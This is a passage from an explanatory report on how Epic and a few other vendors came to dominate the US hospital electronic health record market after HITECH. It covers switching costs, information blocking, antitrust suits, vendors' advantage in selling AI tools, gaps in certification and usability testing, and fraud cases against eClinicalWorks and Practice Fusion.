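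Abulibdeh and colleagues offer almost the opposite explanation, that the early certification tests were too easy and let vendors enter the market with products that were not ready for the later stages. Hospitals that had bought those products then moved to better-resourced vendors such as Epic. Both accounts could be true, since a test can require a lot of paperwork and still reveal little about how well a product works on a ward. But the remedies differ. If certification cost too much, the government should have made it cheaper for small vendors. If the tests were too lenient, some of the later concentration came from hospitals abandoning products that should never have qualified, and the government should have made the first tests harder.

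### Hospital mergers

Hospitals were merging over the same years, and a health system that buys a hospital may move it onto the system's own EHR. The American Medical Association found that the average HHI of local hospital markets rose from 3,722 in 2013 to 4,205 in 2024. If mergers drove vendor concentration, it could have risen even without HITECH.

The early evidence that hospital mergers explain this concentration is weak. Adler-Milstein and Holmgren followed 4,720 hospitals from 2012 to 2016, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Is the Link Between Hospital Mergers and EHR Consolidation Overstated?* (2019). Health systems bought 88 of these hospitals between 2012 and 2014. Of the 88, 18 already used their new owner's main vendor, 31 switched to it, and 39 had not switched by 2016. Nearly three quarters of the hospitals that switched went to Epic or Cerner, so mergers did contribute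 to concentration. But 31 hospitals are less than 1% of the sample, far too few to explain much of the national change.

Mergers seem to have mattered more later. Blauer and Warburton attribute about half of Cerner's hospital losses in 2021 to larger organisations that bought its customers and moved them to Epic. A health system can also move hospitals it has owned for years to a single vendor. In 2024 one large system moved 41 hospitals from Meditech to Epic, and two organisations accounted for 67 of the hospitals that chose Epic that year. Decisions by a few executives can therefore noticeably change national market shares.

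### The value of using the same system as the neighbours

Hospitals also gain from sharing a vendor with the hospitals around them. *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2024) reports that in 2022, 38% of primary care doctors found it very easy to use information from outside organisations with the same vendor, but only 8% did when the vendor was different. The paper also uses Medicare records from 2005 to 2019 to examine what changed when two hospitals with different vendors came to share one. Charges fell by 3.7% for patients transferred between them, and hospital admissions within 60 days fell by 11% for patients referred between them.

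The two hospitals also began to send each other more patients. Transfers rose 8% and referrals 9 to 10%. This gives a hospital a financial reason to choose the same vendor as its neighbours, because patients bring revenue. It also makes the leading vendor more attractive as more hospitals join, which economists call a network effect. Epic benefited most because its customers exchanged data with one another better than other vendors' customers did.

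Sharing a vendor was probably itself responsible for much of the change in how many patients hospitals shared. To test whether hospitals that already planned to work together had simply chosen the same software, Dix and colleagues excluded hospitals that changed owner, and the results held. They also found no effect on patient sharing among hospitals that switched vendors without ending up on the same one.

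So concentration had benefits. In an updated analysis, *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2026) estimated that if every hospital used Epic, patients and hospitals would get 61% of the gains from perfect data exchange. Between 2013 and 2019, the country achieved about a third of the possible gains. Better technology produced 70% of that progress, and hospitals' increasing use of the same vendors produced the other 30%.

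The all-Epic estimate leaves out the higher prices and weaker innovation that a monopoly might bring. It also leaves out the risk, raised in an opinion article in BenefitsLink's *Electronic Health Record Market Consolidation and Implications for Cybersecurity* (2025), that one security failure could affect most hospitals at once. Dix and colleagues suggest that enforcing a minimum standard of data exchange could bring many of the same benefits without concentrating the market. If HITECH had enforced its call for interoperable systems, so that products from different vendors exchanged data well from the start, hospitals would have had less reason to choose the same vendor as their neighbours. The network effect is therefore partly a result of how Congress and the agencies designed the programme.

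### The case for Epic

Epic's defenders say it won because hospitals preferred it. Abulibdeh and colleagues, themselves critics of Epic, set out this case at length. No law required any hospital to choose Epic, and hospitals compared it with alternatives before buying. The buyers include leading academic medical centres, which have the expertise to judge a complicated product. Epic installs its software with its own staff, while many competitors rely on outside consultants, so a hospital knows whom to hold responsible if the installation goes wrong.

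The defenders also point to the product, a single integrated system that Epic built while competitors bought other companies and had to join their products together. KLAS's customers rate it highly, and Health Data Management's *Unpacking the dynamics of the hospital EMR market* credits it with an extremely loyal customer base. Because Epic is private, it can invest for the long term without pressure from the stock market. According to hitdoc's *Epic didnt win the ehr wars*, Faulkner has said that Epic puts about half of its operating expenses into research and development, compared with 19% at Cerner at the time. On this view, Epic's prices reflect the value of an integrated product, and its network of hospitals, which exchanges more than 20 million patient records a day, benefits patients.

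Defenders add that every complex business system is expensive to replace, and that hospitals would leave Epic if it were bad enough. This is the weakest part of their case, because a dissatisfied hospital may still stay if leaving would cost more than it's worth. But switching costs protect Epic's rivals too. Most hospitals already had an EHR by the late 2010s, so Epic had to win many of its later customers from other vendors, and those hospitals accepted the cost of moving. Lock-in therefore can't explain why 77 hospitals joined Epic in 2025, though it can help explain why only one left.

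Over the past decade, large health systems choosing a long-term EHR chose only Epic, according to KLAS findings quoted in HFMA's *Innovation and Disruption*. This partly reflects Oracle Health's troubles. KLAS analysts reported that satisfaction with its main product had kept falling amid layoffs and restructuring after the 2022 takeover. Buyers may also want Epic's network more than its software. Of the 23 organisations that replaced Meditech with a competitor in 2024, 19 chose Epic, and they often mentioned the benefit of exchanging data with nearby Epic customers.

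Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that Epic often gives its customers good value, but argue that a company can do so and still have enough power to harm competition. They cite lawsuits in which rivals accuse Epic of abusing its position, which Epic denies. This is a serious objection to leaving such a market alone, but it does not show that HITECH created the market.

### Which cause mattered most?

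Researchers could separate the law's effect from other causes by looking at hospitals that HITECH left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, as Adler-Milstein and Jha did for adoption. If a few vendors became just as dominant there, the payments would probably not be the main cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because many of these hospitals belong to larger systems that choose their software for them. Researchers could also compare hospitals that bought shortly before a payment deadline with similar hospitals that bought when no deadline was near. None of the studies described here makes either comparison. Holmgren and Apathy's figures begin in 2012, a year after the first payments, so they do not show whether the market was already concentrating before the law.

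Dix and colleagues come closest to answering this. They studied the 26% of hospitals that changed vendor exactly once between 2005 and 2017. Of these, 69% moved to the main vendor in their own health system and 13% moved away from it, while 39% moved to the most common vendor in their local market and 9% moved away from it. This suggests that health systems influenced the choice more than neighbouring hospitals did. But the groups overlap, because a system's main vendor is often also the most common one nearby, and the figures do not show why the system had chosen that vendor.

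The index rose by about 1,050 points between 2012 and 2018. If the bed-based figure of 3,680 for 2024 is comparable, it rose by a similar amount over the next six years, when most hospitals already had a certified EHR. Any remaining Medicare penalty gave these hospitals no reason to switch from one certified product to another. The law could still have had an indirect effect, since the customers Epic gained during the rush made it more attractive to hospitals that chose later.

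Deadlines and certification costs should have favoured all the large vendors, including Cerner. Yet Blauer and Warburton found that, apart from government contracts, no large health system new to Cerner has chosen it since 2013, when the bonus payments were still under way. Most likely, HITECH sped up the decline of small vendors, while product quality, decisions by growing health systems and the influence of neighbouring hospitals put Epic ahead of the other large vendors. How much each contributed is unknown.

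### Did doctors' offices follow the same path?

HITECH also applied bonuses, penalties and product certification to doctors' offices. If those were enough to concentrate a market, a few vendors should have come to dominate the office market as well.

Evidence on doctors' offices is thin. Holmgren and Apathy studied only hospitals, and without a similar index for offices it is impossible to say whether concentration rose as fast there. Offices use at least partly different vendors. *Assessment of Satisfaction With the Electronic Health Record Among Physicians* used a national survey that included enough users of athenahealth, eClinicalWorks and NextGen to list each vendor alongside Epic and Cerner. None of the three is a leading hospital vendor. Success in offices did not easily carry over to hospitals. eClinicalWorks tried to enter the hospital market, but Healthcare Dive reported that it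 had no verified new contracts in 2018 and that the hospitals that had already signed up were still waiting for a first test version.

Hospitals have bought many independent practices, and the health system, rather than the doctors, then chooses the EHR. This may now be moving offices towards the hospital vendors, and it has little to do with HITECH. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that these purchases have brought thousands of physicians onto Epic who never compared it with another product.

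## Why is it so hard for a hospital to change vendor?

Changing an EHR costs so much that a hospital will often keep one its staff dislike. Part of the cost is that of moving any large organisation to new software. The rest depends on how easily patients' records can be moved between vendors. HITECH set no penalty for systems that shared data badly, and Congress didn't provide for fines on vendors that obstructed sharing until 2016.

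### Working out whether to leave

A hospital gains from changing vendor only if

**annual gain × years of use > switching cost**

The annual gain is how much more the new product is worth to the hospital each year, after allowing for any difference in fees. The table shows the switching cost for an imaginary hospital with 300 beds and 3,000 staff. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a study.

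| Cost | How it arises | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences and installation | One-off payments to the new vendor and consultants | $30 million |
| Data conversion | Moving and checking old records, and keeping an archive of the rest | $5 million |
| Retraining | 3,000 staff × 20 hours × $50 an hour | $3 million |
| Lost output | Clinics that earn $20 million a month see 20% fewer patients for two months | $8 million |
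| Rebuilt connections | 100 links to laboratories, pharmacies, scanners and insurers × $40,000 | $4 million |
| Total | | $50 million |

Suppose switching to a new EHR costs $50 million and the hospital expects to use it for ten years. If the new EHR would be worth $4 million more a year than the current one, the total gain is $40 million, so the hospital should stay with a product it knows to be worse. Switching would break even at $5 million a year if the timing of the gains didn't matter. But the hospital pays at the start and collects the gains over ten years. If it discounts future money at 5% a year, the break-even point rises to about $6.5 million a year. Even ten annual gains of $6 million would be worth only about $46 million today.

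Because switching is so expensive, the present vendor could raise its fees by almost $1 million a year, ignoring the discount, before the hospital had reason to leave. It also has less reason to redesign a screen that doctors hate. A rival may keep the customer for decades, so it can afford to cover some of the $50 million by cutting its price. Lock-in is therefore weakest where several vendors compete hard for the customer, but large health systems have had few such vendors to choose from in recent years.

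Real moves can cost far more than in this example. Abulibdeh and colleagues estimate that a move costs a large health system between hundreds of millions of dollars and more than $1 billion, including licences, consultants, data conversion and the redesign of staff's work. A hospital with an obsolete EHR would have to spend some of that even if it kept its vendor, so the relevant figure is the extra cost of moving compared with staying and upgrading.

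Data conversion is hard because each vendor organises records in its own way. One system may store a drug's dose, unit and frequency in three fields, while another stores them in one. Staff have to match the fields and then check the results, since a wrongly converted dose could harm a patient. Federal rules issued in 2020 required vendors of certified EHRs to offer, by the end of 2023, an export of all the electronic health information they hold on a hospital's patients. But each vendor may choose its own export format as long as it publishes a description, so the new vendor still has to translate the data.

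Staffing also makes it harder to change vendor. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that Epic requires certified staff to configure its system and that few are available. Epic's non-compete agreements have affected nearly 4,500 firms with links to the company. These agreements may stop experienced people from helping a hospital leave Epic, although some states will not enforce them. More than 90% of American medical students and residents also train on Epic. Because many new doctors already know the software, it is cheaper for a hospital to join Epic and more expensive to move to another vendor.

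### What a hospital loses by leaving its neighbours' network

A hospital that leaves the vendor its neighbours use also makes it harder to exchange data with them. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite research that scored data exchange at 0.68 between sites with the same vendor and 0.22 between sites with different ones. The costs in the table discourage any change of vendor, but easier exchange favours the vendor that is common locally. It gives a hospital surrounded by Epic customers another reason to stay with Epic, or partly offsets the costs of switching to it.

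Castillo, Sirbu and Davis (2018), in *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies*, used a 2013 survey to measure the effect across 1,871 hospitals. They looked at whether each hospital electronically sent summaries of patients' care to providers outside its own health system. The odds that it did were 5.4 times higher if every hospital in the region used its vendor than if none did.

Abulibdeh and colleagues overstate this result when they say hospitals were "more than five times as likely" to exchange data. The 5.4 applies to the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of hospitals shared summaries where nobody else in the region had their vendor, the odds would be 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 5.4 gives a probability of 84%, so sharing would be about 1.7 times as likely where everybody else had their vendor. Smaller differences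 in the vendor's regional share matter less. By the same estimate, a ten-percentage-point rise would increase the odds by about 18%.

Castillo and colleagues also found that technical compatibility was associated with more sharing. The odds of sharing were about three times higher for hospitals that could produce a summary in one of two standard formats, and almost twice as high for those whose EHR could send one to a different vendor's system. State programmes to encourage exchange had no significant effect. The survey shows only correlations, and hospitals that already worked closely together may have chosen the same vendor for that reason. But a later study by Dix and colleagues, which followed hospitals as they changed vendor, had similar results.

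Neutral regional exchanges offered a way round the problem by letting a hospital connect once and share records with every other member, whatever software each one used. *The relationship between hospital and ehr vendor market dynamics* reports that 298 of 469 local markets had such an exchange in 2014, but on average only 47% of the hospitals in those markets took part. Participation was 11 percentage points lower where vendors competed most closely than where one dominated. The study suggests that competing vendors may be reluctant to support an exchange that would make it easier for customers to leave.

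Markets where Epic had at least half of the beds were 14 percentage points more likely to have one of these exchanges. This contradicts another of the study's hypotheses, that Epic's own network would displace them. A dominant vendor's private network can evidently coexist with a public one.

### Why hospitals and vendors might withhold data

Information blocking means interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. A hospital may do it to keep patients, who have a reason to return if their records are hard to move. A vendor may do it to keep hospitals as customers, or to earn fees for each connection. Patients may need repeated scans as a result, but they have no say in the contract between the hospital and the vendor.

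In April 2015 Congress required hospitals and doctors who claimed to be meaningful users to declare that they had not knowingly limited interoperability. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 restricted information blocking itself, including by vendors. Vendors and exchange networks could face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The standard is looser for hospitals and doctors, who break the rule only if they know that a practice is unreasonable. A vendor can also be liable if it should have known that it was interfering with exchange.

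The penalties took years to put in place. ONC first had to write exceptions for legitimate reasons to refuse a request, such as protecting privacy or preventing harm, and its rules took effect in April 2021. The health department's inspector general began enforcing the fines for vendors in September 2023. A 2024 rule set the penalty for hospitals at the loss of three quarters of the annual increase in their Medicare rates, the same cut HITECH had used against hospitals that did not demonstrate meaningful use. By the time a vendor could be fined, most hospitals had been using their systems for years and the market was already highly concentrated.

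Enforcement has been weak. When the department promised a crackdown in September 2025, it had not publicly announced a single fine against a vendor. It can also revoke a vendor's certification, and Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* has since reported its threat to do so. Revocation would punish the vendor severely, but it would also hurt the vendor's customers, who need a certified EHR to avoid Medicare cuts. This makes the threat harder for the government to carry out against vendors that have locked in more hospitals.

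Information blocking may have become less common. In July 2026 ONC reported that fewer regional exchanges were encountering it, although some companies might still be doing it often (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*). These reports come from organisations that ask for data, and those organisations may count a lawful refusal as blocking or miss a subtle delay. The reports also do not show whether fear of fines, better technology or the spread of a single vendor caused the decline.

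In December 2025 the government proposed to narrow the exceptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS targets information blocking, certification cuts in new rule* reports that officials wanted to change or remove those that companies could misuse. According to AHIMA's *HTI-5 Summary FAQ*, the proposal would remove a condition that lets a company refuse some requests from outsiders to add to or change data in a record. The proposal would also remove or revise a condition that lets a company refuse a request as infeasible after it has offered other ways to obtain the data.

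ONC issued the final rule in October 2026 without these changes. The rule removed 14 certification criteria and revised seven, but ONC delayed its decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The existing exceptions therefore remain in force for now. The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), had objected to the information blocking proposals and welcomed the extra time to consider them.

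The part of the rule that ONC completed may help new vendors. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that cheaper certification will lower barriers to entry and give providers more choice. That would address one possible cause of market concentration, but it does little for a hospital facing a $50 million bill to leave its vendor. Rules that made the hospital's data and connections easier to move would help it more.

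### The lawsuits against Epic

Three lawsuits accuse Epic of using its control over records to hold back competitors. They concern different markets, and only the one from Texas is mainly about hospitals' choice of EHR.

Particle Health, a start-up that retrieves patients' records for other companies, sued Epic in September 2024. The two compete in what Particle calls payer platforms, software that lets insurers collect large numbers of records. Particle alleges that in March 2024 Epic stopped answering requests from 34 of Particle's customers, about a fifth of the total, and told customers that it would restore access only if they left Particle. It also alleges that Epic, which used to approve new Particle customers in less than two days, began taking more than a month in many cases.

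Epic's defence is that it was protecting patients. The companies exchanged records through Carequality, a national framework whose members can request records for treatment. Epic said that some of Particle's customers had claimed to be treating patients when they wanted the records for something else. It told hospitals that one customer had used the records to find potential plaintiffs.

Carequality's steering committee upheld part of Epic's complaint in October 2024, about six months after Epic had cut the customers off (Buchwald, 2025, *Particle Health Inc. v. Epic Systems Corp*). It found that two of the three customers in dispute had made improper requests and barred them for 12 months. It also put Particle on a six-month corrective plan. But it let the third customer continue once Particle had obtained certain assurances, and it rejected Epic's claim that Particle had hidden who was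 asking for records.

In September 2025, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed five of Particle's nine claims against Epic, including conspiracy and defamation, but allowed three federal antitrust claims and one of interference with a contract to proceed, Healthcare Dive reported. When deciding whether to dismiss claims, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Epic had broken the law. The next step was to gather evidence on how to define the market, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*. If payer platforms are not a separate market, Particle will find it much harder to show that Epic could monopolise them.

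CureIS Healthcare, which sells software that connects the systems used to administer managed-care insurance, sued Epic in California in May 2025 (CureIS Healthcare, 2025). It alleges that Epic restricted its access to data, interfered with its customers and had an "Epic-first" policy that required them to use Epic's products where these existed. Epic disputes the claims, and The Sequoia Project's *CureIS Healthcare, Inc. vs. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending.

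Texas sued Epic in December 2025, alleging that it delays or denies rival EHR companies' access to data, penalises hospitals that try competing applications, and uses contracts and technical restrictions to discourage customers from switching, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Texas Takes Aim at Epic Systems in Sweeping Challenge* (2025). If Texas proves the allegations about switching, it will have shown that Epic deliberately created some of the difficulty hospitals face in leaving.

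Epic denied all of this in January 2026 and said it would ask the court to dismiss the case. *Epic pushes back on Texas AG lawsuit* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Epic argued the state had not identified any anticompetitive conduct. Texas has an advantage over Particle and CureIS because a state can demand evidence before it sues. Keeler (2025), in *Epic's Two-Front War*, writes that Texas had already used this power and that its evidence could help the two companies, whose own attempts to obtain documents had stalled.

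Epic's privacy argument has some merit. In January 2026 Epic and several of its customers brought their own case against Health Gorilla, a company that handles record requests, and others over alleged misuse of patients' records, according to The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*. One of the defendants, GuardDog Telehealth, has since admitted improper sharing, according to Healthcare Dive's list of stories on interoperability. Someone has to stop companies from obtaining records under false pretences. But Epic can cut off a company that also competes with it, and a start-up may lose its customers before anyone independent has decided who was right.

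### How record vendors gain an advantage in AI

A hospital buying AI faces a smaller version of the same calculation. An outside tool has to read the record, and often write to it, so the hospital must pay to connect the tool and keep the connection working. To use the EHR vendor's own tool, the hospital may have to do little more than switch it on.

An independent company's ambient scribe, for example, might be worth $300,000 more a year to a hospital than the EHR vendor's. If it costs $500,000 to connect and $200,000 a year to maintain, then over a three-year contract the hospital would gain $900,000 but spend an extra $1.1 million, so it would sensibly choose the vendor's weaker product. If the vendor also bundles its AI tools, the independent company may have to compete with a scribe that costs the hospital nothing extra.

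Hospitals do seem to buy AI from their EHR vendors. Wachter's *Damn it, they’re good* cites a 2025 study in which 79% of hospitals that had implemented AI chose tools from their EHR vendor, most often Epic. This is a percentage of hospitals, not of tools, so a hospital with one tool from Epic and nine from other companies could be among the 79%. The figure shows how many of these hospitals use at least some AI from their EHR vendor, but not how much of the market those vendors hold.

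Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, says that managers most often describe their approach to buying AI as "Epic-first", meaning that they look to Epic by default, even when they know of better tools. An administrator at one large health system said it would take a B-grade tool from Epic over an A-minus tool from another company. CureIS uses the same phrase for a rule that it says Epic imposed on customers, which a court could forbid. Wachter is describing a habit that hospitals adopted themselves, which would be much harder to change.

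Hospitals that use Epic have good reasons to buy its AI tools too. Epic will almost certainly still be in business in five years, which a hospital cannot assume of a start-up, and a hospital that trusts Epic can avoid assessing dozens of unfamiliar companies. Epic's early sepsis tool performed badly, but Wachter reports no comparable failure since. More than 85% of Epic's EHR customers now use at least one of its AI tools. Each tool is another product the hospital would have to replace if it left Epic, so buying AI from the EHR vendor can make it even harder to change vendor.

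An outside company's position can change quickly, as it did with scribes. Epic at first chose not to build one and instead partnered with the start-up Abridge, in which it invested, and with Nuance, which Microsoft owns. Both could then advertise easy integration with Epic's EHR, although competitors disputed how much the partnerships helped. In 2025 Epic announced its own scribe. Abridge now has to compete with a company whose software most of its potential customers already use, and it has tried to reassure them by describing plans for a broader set of clinical tools.

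Announcements alone can slow competitors down. According to Wachter, Epic often presents AI tools at its annual users' meeting six to 12 months before they are ready. A hospital that expects to get a tool with its EHR next year has little reason to sign a contract with a start-up today. This can be true even if Epic is honestly telling its customers what it plans to build.

Wachter describes a 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA* in which he, Julia Adler-Milstein and Sara Murray argue that Epic's position is likely to discourage investment and innovation in health care AI. They propose policies to give other companies a fairer chance, the most important of which would make it easier to connect outside tools to the EHR. Wachter is less certain whether the government should also restrict Epic itself. He advises three companies that may compete with Epic in AI, which is a reason for some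 caution about his account, though he also credits Epic with winning the EHR market largely by having the best product.

Making connections easier would address the problem directly. In the scribe example, halving the costs of connecting and maintaining the tool would reduce the total from $1.1 million to $550,000, and the better product would win. The number of hospitals using Epic would not matter as long as its competitors could access the record on similar terms.

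AHIMA's summary shows that the proposals ONC postponed in October 2026 would have confirmed that the rules on access to health information cover automated systems, including autonomous AI. They would also have removed the condition on changes to the record, which could have helped outside tools that need to write notes or enter orders as well as read the record. ONC has published guidance on automated access, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), but a start-up would be safer relying on a rule.

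Epic has announced Agent Factory, a platform on which hospitals can build and monitor their own AI agents. Wachter says it is unclear whether the platform will make it easier to test and connect tools from other companies.

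## Why did certified software still endanger patients?

A hospital that cannot easily change vendors must keep using the EHR it bought, so it matters whether the product was safe when the hospital bought it. Under HITECH, the government's main check was certification. Certification tests showed that a product could perform certain functions on the vendor's own set-up. They revealed little about how easily a doctor could make a mistake with it or how well it would work once a hospital had configured it. According to federal prosecutors, at least two vendors also won certification for products that did not meet the criteria.

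### What a vendor had to demonstrate

ONC wrote the criteria as federal regulations, with advice from committees that included vendors, hospitals and doctors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, drafted the early test procedures. ONC authorised private laboratories to test the software and private bodies to certify it, and these organisations charged the vendors.

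For each criterion, the vendor demonstrated its product using a procedure the government had published in advance. To test drug warnings, for example, the vendor would prescribe a medicine that conflicted with another on an imaginary patient's list, and the tester would check that a warning appeared. Passing showed that the software could give a warning, but not that a doctor would notice it among the dozens of irrelevant ones that might appear the same morning.

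Publishing the test procedures was fair to vendors, but it also let them prepare for the test rather than for hospital use. The laboratories competed for vendors' business, so they had little reason to be strict. In 2016 ONC gave itself the power to review certified products directly, order corrections and terminate certifications (Federal Register, 2025), but by then nearly all hospitals had bought their systems. ONC also required some testing of products in real use. However, Co, Strasberg and colleagues judge in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026) that the programme's evaluations after installation "were never effective".

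### Testing for usability

One criterion, safety-enhanced design, did address usability by requiring vendors to apply user-centred design to functions such as ordering drugs and warning of drug interactions. In user-centred design, a company watches doctors and nurses try the product, notes where they go wrong, changes the design and tests it again. ONC's guide, *Safety-enhanced design* (2025), sets a minimum of ten participants for each function. Vendors had to report the results but did not have to keep errors below any particular rate.

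A test with ten participants will usually find a common problem but miss a rare one. Suppose a confusing screen leads one doctor in ten to choose the wrong dose. The chance that all ten participants choose correctly, and the test misses the problem, is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the screen misleads one doctor in a hundred, the test would miss the problem 90% of the time. At that rate, in a hospital where doctors place 2,000 drug orders a day on that screen, they would choose about 20 wrong doses a day.

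Many vendors did not meet even the modest usability standards of the time. Ratwani, Benda and colleagues (2015), in *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*, read the test reports of 41 vendors with certified products. The rules required vendors to state which design process they used, but 34% did not. Guidance at the time recommended testing with at least 15 participants, but 63% of the vendors used fewer, and only 22% used at least 15 people with clinical backgrounds. Two vendors used their own employees as participants.

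The certification bodies had approved these products without evidence required by the rules, and outsiders discovered this only because ONC published the reports. A missing description does not prove that a product was badly designed, and a vendor might have done more testing than it reported.

### The same software in different hospitals

Hospital staff change an EHR from the version the vendor demonstrated. They decide which warnings doctors see, which doses appear first and which orders need a second approval. Co and colleagues note that certification did not assess these choices because testing every hospital's installation would have been so hard.

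Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and the University of Utah built a test for installed EHR systems. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals, now runs the test. A hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients, each with an age, weight, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, into the EHR its doctors use. A doctor or other prescriber then orders medicines for these patients, including some dangerous ones, and records any warning. The score is the percentage of unsafe orders that set off the right warning. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, which makes it harder to prepare for the test.

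*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018. A third of the unsafe orders therefore still produced no proper warning in 2018, when nearly every hospital had a certified EHR. More recent scores average about 75%, according to Co and colleagues.

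Co and colleagues ran the 2018 test on Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug risks that hospitals connect to their EHRs, to see whether the software or the set-up was to blame. They tested it with every warning switched on, before any hospital had changed it, and compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used it.

| Type of unsafe order | Medi-Span with all warnings on | Average hospital using Medi-Span |
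| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's illness | 100% | 36.1% |
| Dangerous combination of drugs | 100% | 78% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |

Individual hospitals scored from 24% to 100%. Across 358 hospitals tested between 2017 and 2019, EHR vendor explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Two of the researchers work for Medi-Span's maker, which benefits from a finding that hospitals are at fault. But the wide range among hospitals with the same EHR is hard to explain otherwise, and earlier research on the test found the same pattern.

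The 94% is not a sensible target for hospitals. Doctors who see every possible warning soon learn to dismiss them, so a hospital may have good reasons to switch many off. The average hospital's failure to warn about 19% of potentially fatal orders is harder to defend.

How a hospital installs software can affect patient safety. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) examined a Pittsburgh children's hospital that introduced computerised ordering in six days. The death rate among children transferred there rose from 2.8% to 6.6%. Among other problems, staff could no longer order medicines before a child arrived, which delayed treatment. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found no increase in deaths in the intensive care unit of a Seattle children's hospital that installed the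 same vendor's software after learning from Pittsburgh's experience.

Both installations came before HITECH, so the law did not create this danger, but its deadlines gave hospitals less time to find such problems.

### How much harm does poor design cause?

In KFF Health News' *Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools*, Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the hospital system MedStar Health who studies how people use technology, described a typical problem. A doctor ordering Tylenol may have to choose from 30 versions with different doses and purposes. Most doctors will choose correctly most of the time, but a simpler list would prevent some mistakes.

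*Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (Howe, Ratwani and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known search for such harm in incident reports. It covered 1.735 million safety reports that staff in Pennsylvania and at a large mid-Atlantic hospital system filed between 2013 and 2016. In 1,956 reports, staff named a leading EHR vendor or product and described possible harm to a patient, and in 557 of those they explicitly suggested that usability had contributed. Most of the 557 patients needed monitoring, 80 may have suffered temporary harm and seven permanent harm, and two may have needed life-saving treatment or died. Data entry and alert problems accounted for almost half of the cases.

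The 557 reports are 0.03% of the total, which is a poor estimate of how often usability harms patients, because a nurse who reports an overdose will usually describe the drug and the patient and may not think to name the software. Ratwani, Savage and colleagues (2018) read 9,000 reports about children's medicines that probably involved the EHR and found that usability had contributed to 36% of the events. Because they had selected reports with a likely link to the EHR, the 36% can't be applied to all medication errors.

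The federal health department's inspector general found in 2012 that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because staff did not recognise the events as reportable. A doctor who picks the wrong line from a menu may never learn of the mistake. These studies show that certified products had faults that better design could have removed, but they cannot show that EHRs made care more dangerous overall, because they do not measure how many errors the same hospitals would have made on paper.

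Vendors' contracts made it harder for hospitals to warn one another. *Doctors barred from discussing safety glitches in U.S.-funded software* (Tahir, Politico, 2015) examined 11 contracts between health systems and six large vendors. All but one had a confidentiality clause that could cover a great deal of information about the product. A hospital that sent another customer a picture of a dangerous screen might therefore risk a legal dispute. Vendors said the clauses protected their intellectual property and were not meant to suppress safety concerns. Many contracts also protected the vendor from liability for errors, which weakened its financial incentive to prevent them.

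The Cures Act of 2016 banned certified vendors from restricting what customers say about usability or security, with limited exceptions. ONC's rules put the ban into effect in 2020, nine years after the first incentive payments.

### Two vendors that abused the programme

Because the federal bonuses depended on certification, a vendor that failed it would have lost most of its customers. The Department of Justice alleged that this led eClinicalWorks, a large supplier to doctors' offices, to cheat. One test required the software to retrieve standard drug codes from a complete database. The department said that eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes used in the test directly into its software, which passed without being able to retrieve codes from such a database.

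The government also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for drug interactions, and that the company had paid customers to recommend it. The case began after Brendan Delaney, a technician working on the software for New York City, found problems with it. The government argued that doctors who relied on the false certification had unknowingly made false claims for incentive payments, and that eClinicalWorks was responsible. In 2017, the company and three of its founders agreed to pay almost $155 million without admitting wrongdoing. They also had to offer customers free updates and, for those who wanted to leave, a free transfer of their data to another vendor.

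Practice Fusion gave doctors its EHR for free and earned money from advertising and drug companies. Meaningful use required decision support, and Practice Fusion let drug companies pay to influence its alerts. An opioid maker, later identified as Purdue Pharma, paid it nearly $1 million for a pain alert meant to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids. Doctors saw the alert about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, according to court documents.

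In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted taking the payment and agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. The civil case included allegations that it had misled its certification body about whether users could export their data. But even a fully honest application for certification would not have exposed the payment behind the opioid alert, because testers checked that the product could display an alert and had no reason to ask who had paid for its advice.

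HITECH gave eClinicalWorks a motive, because certification was worth so much to its customers. Practice Fusion had an opening because the law had led doctors to expect alerts, and they had little reason to suspect that a drug company had helped write them. Corrupt marketing existed long before the law, but drug companies had rarely been able to reach doctors as they wrote prescriptions.

### Epic's sepsis model

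Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic built a model that estimated each patient's risk from EHR data, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, but few outsiders had published tests of it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did so at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have:

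- flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total
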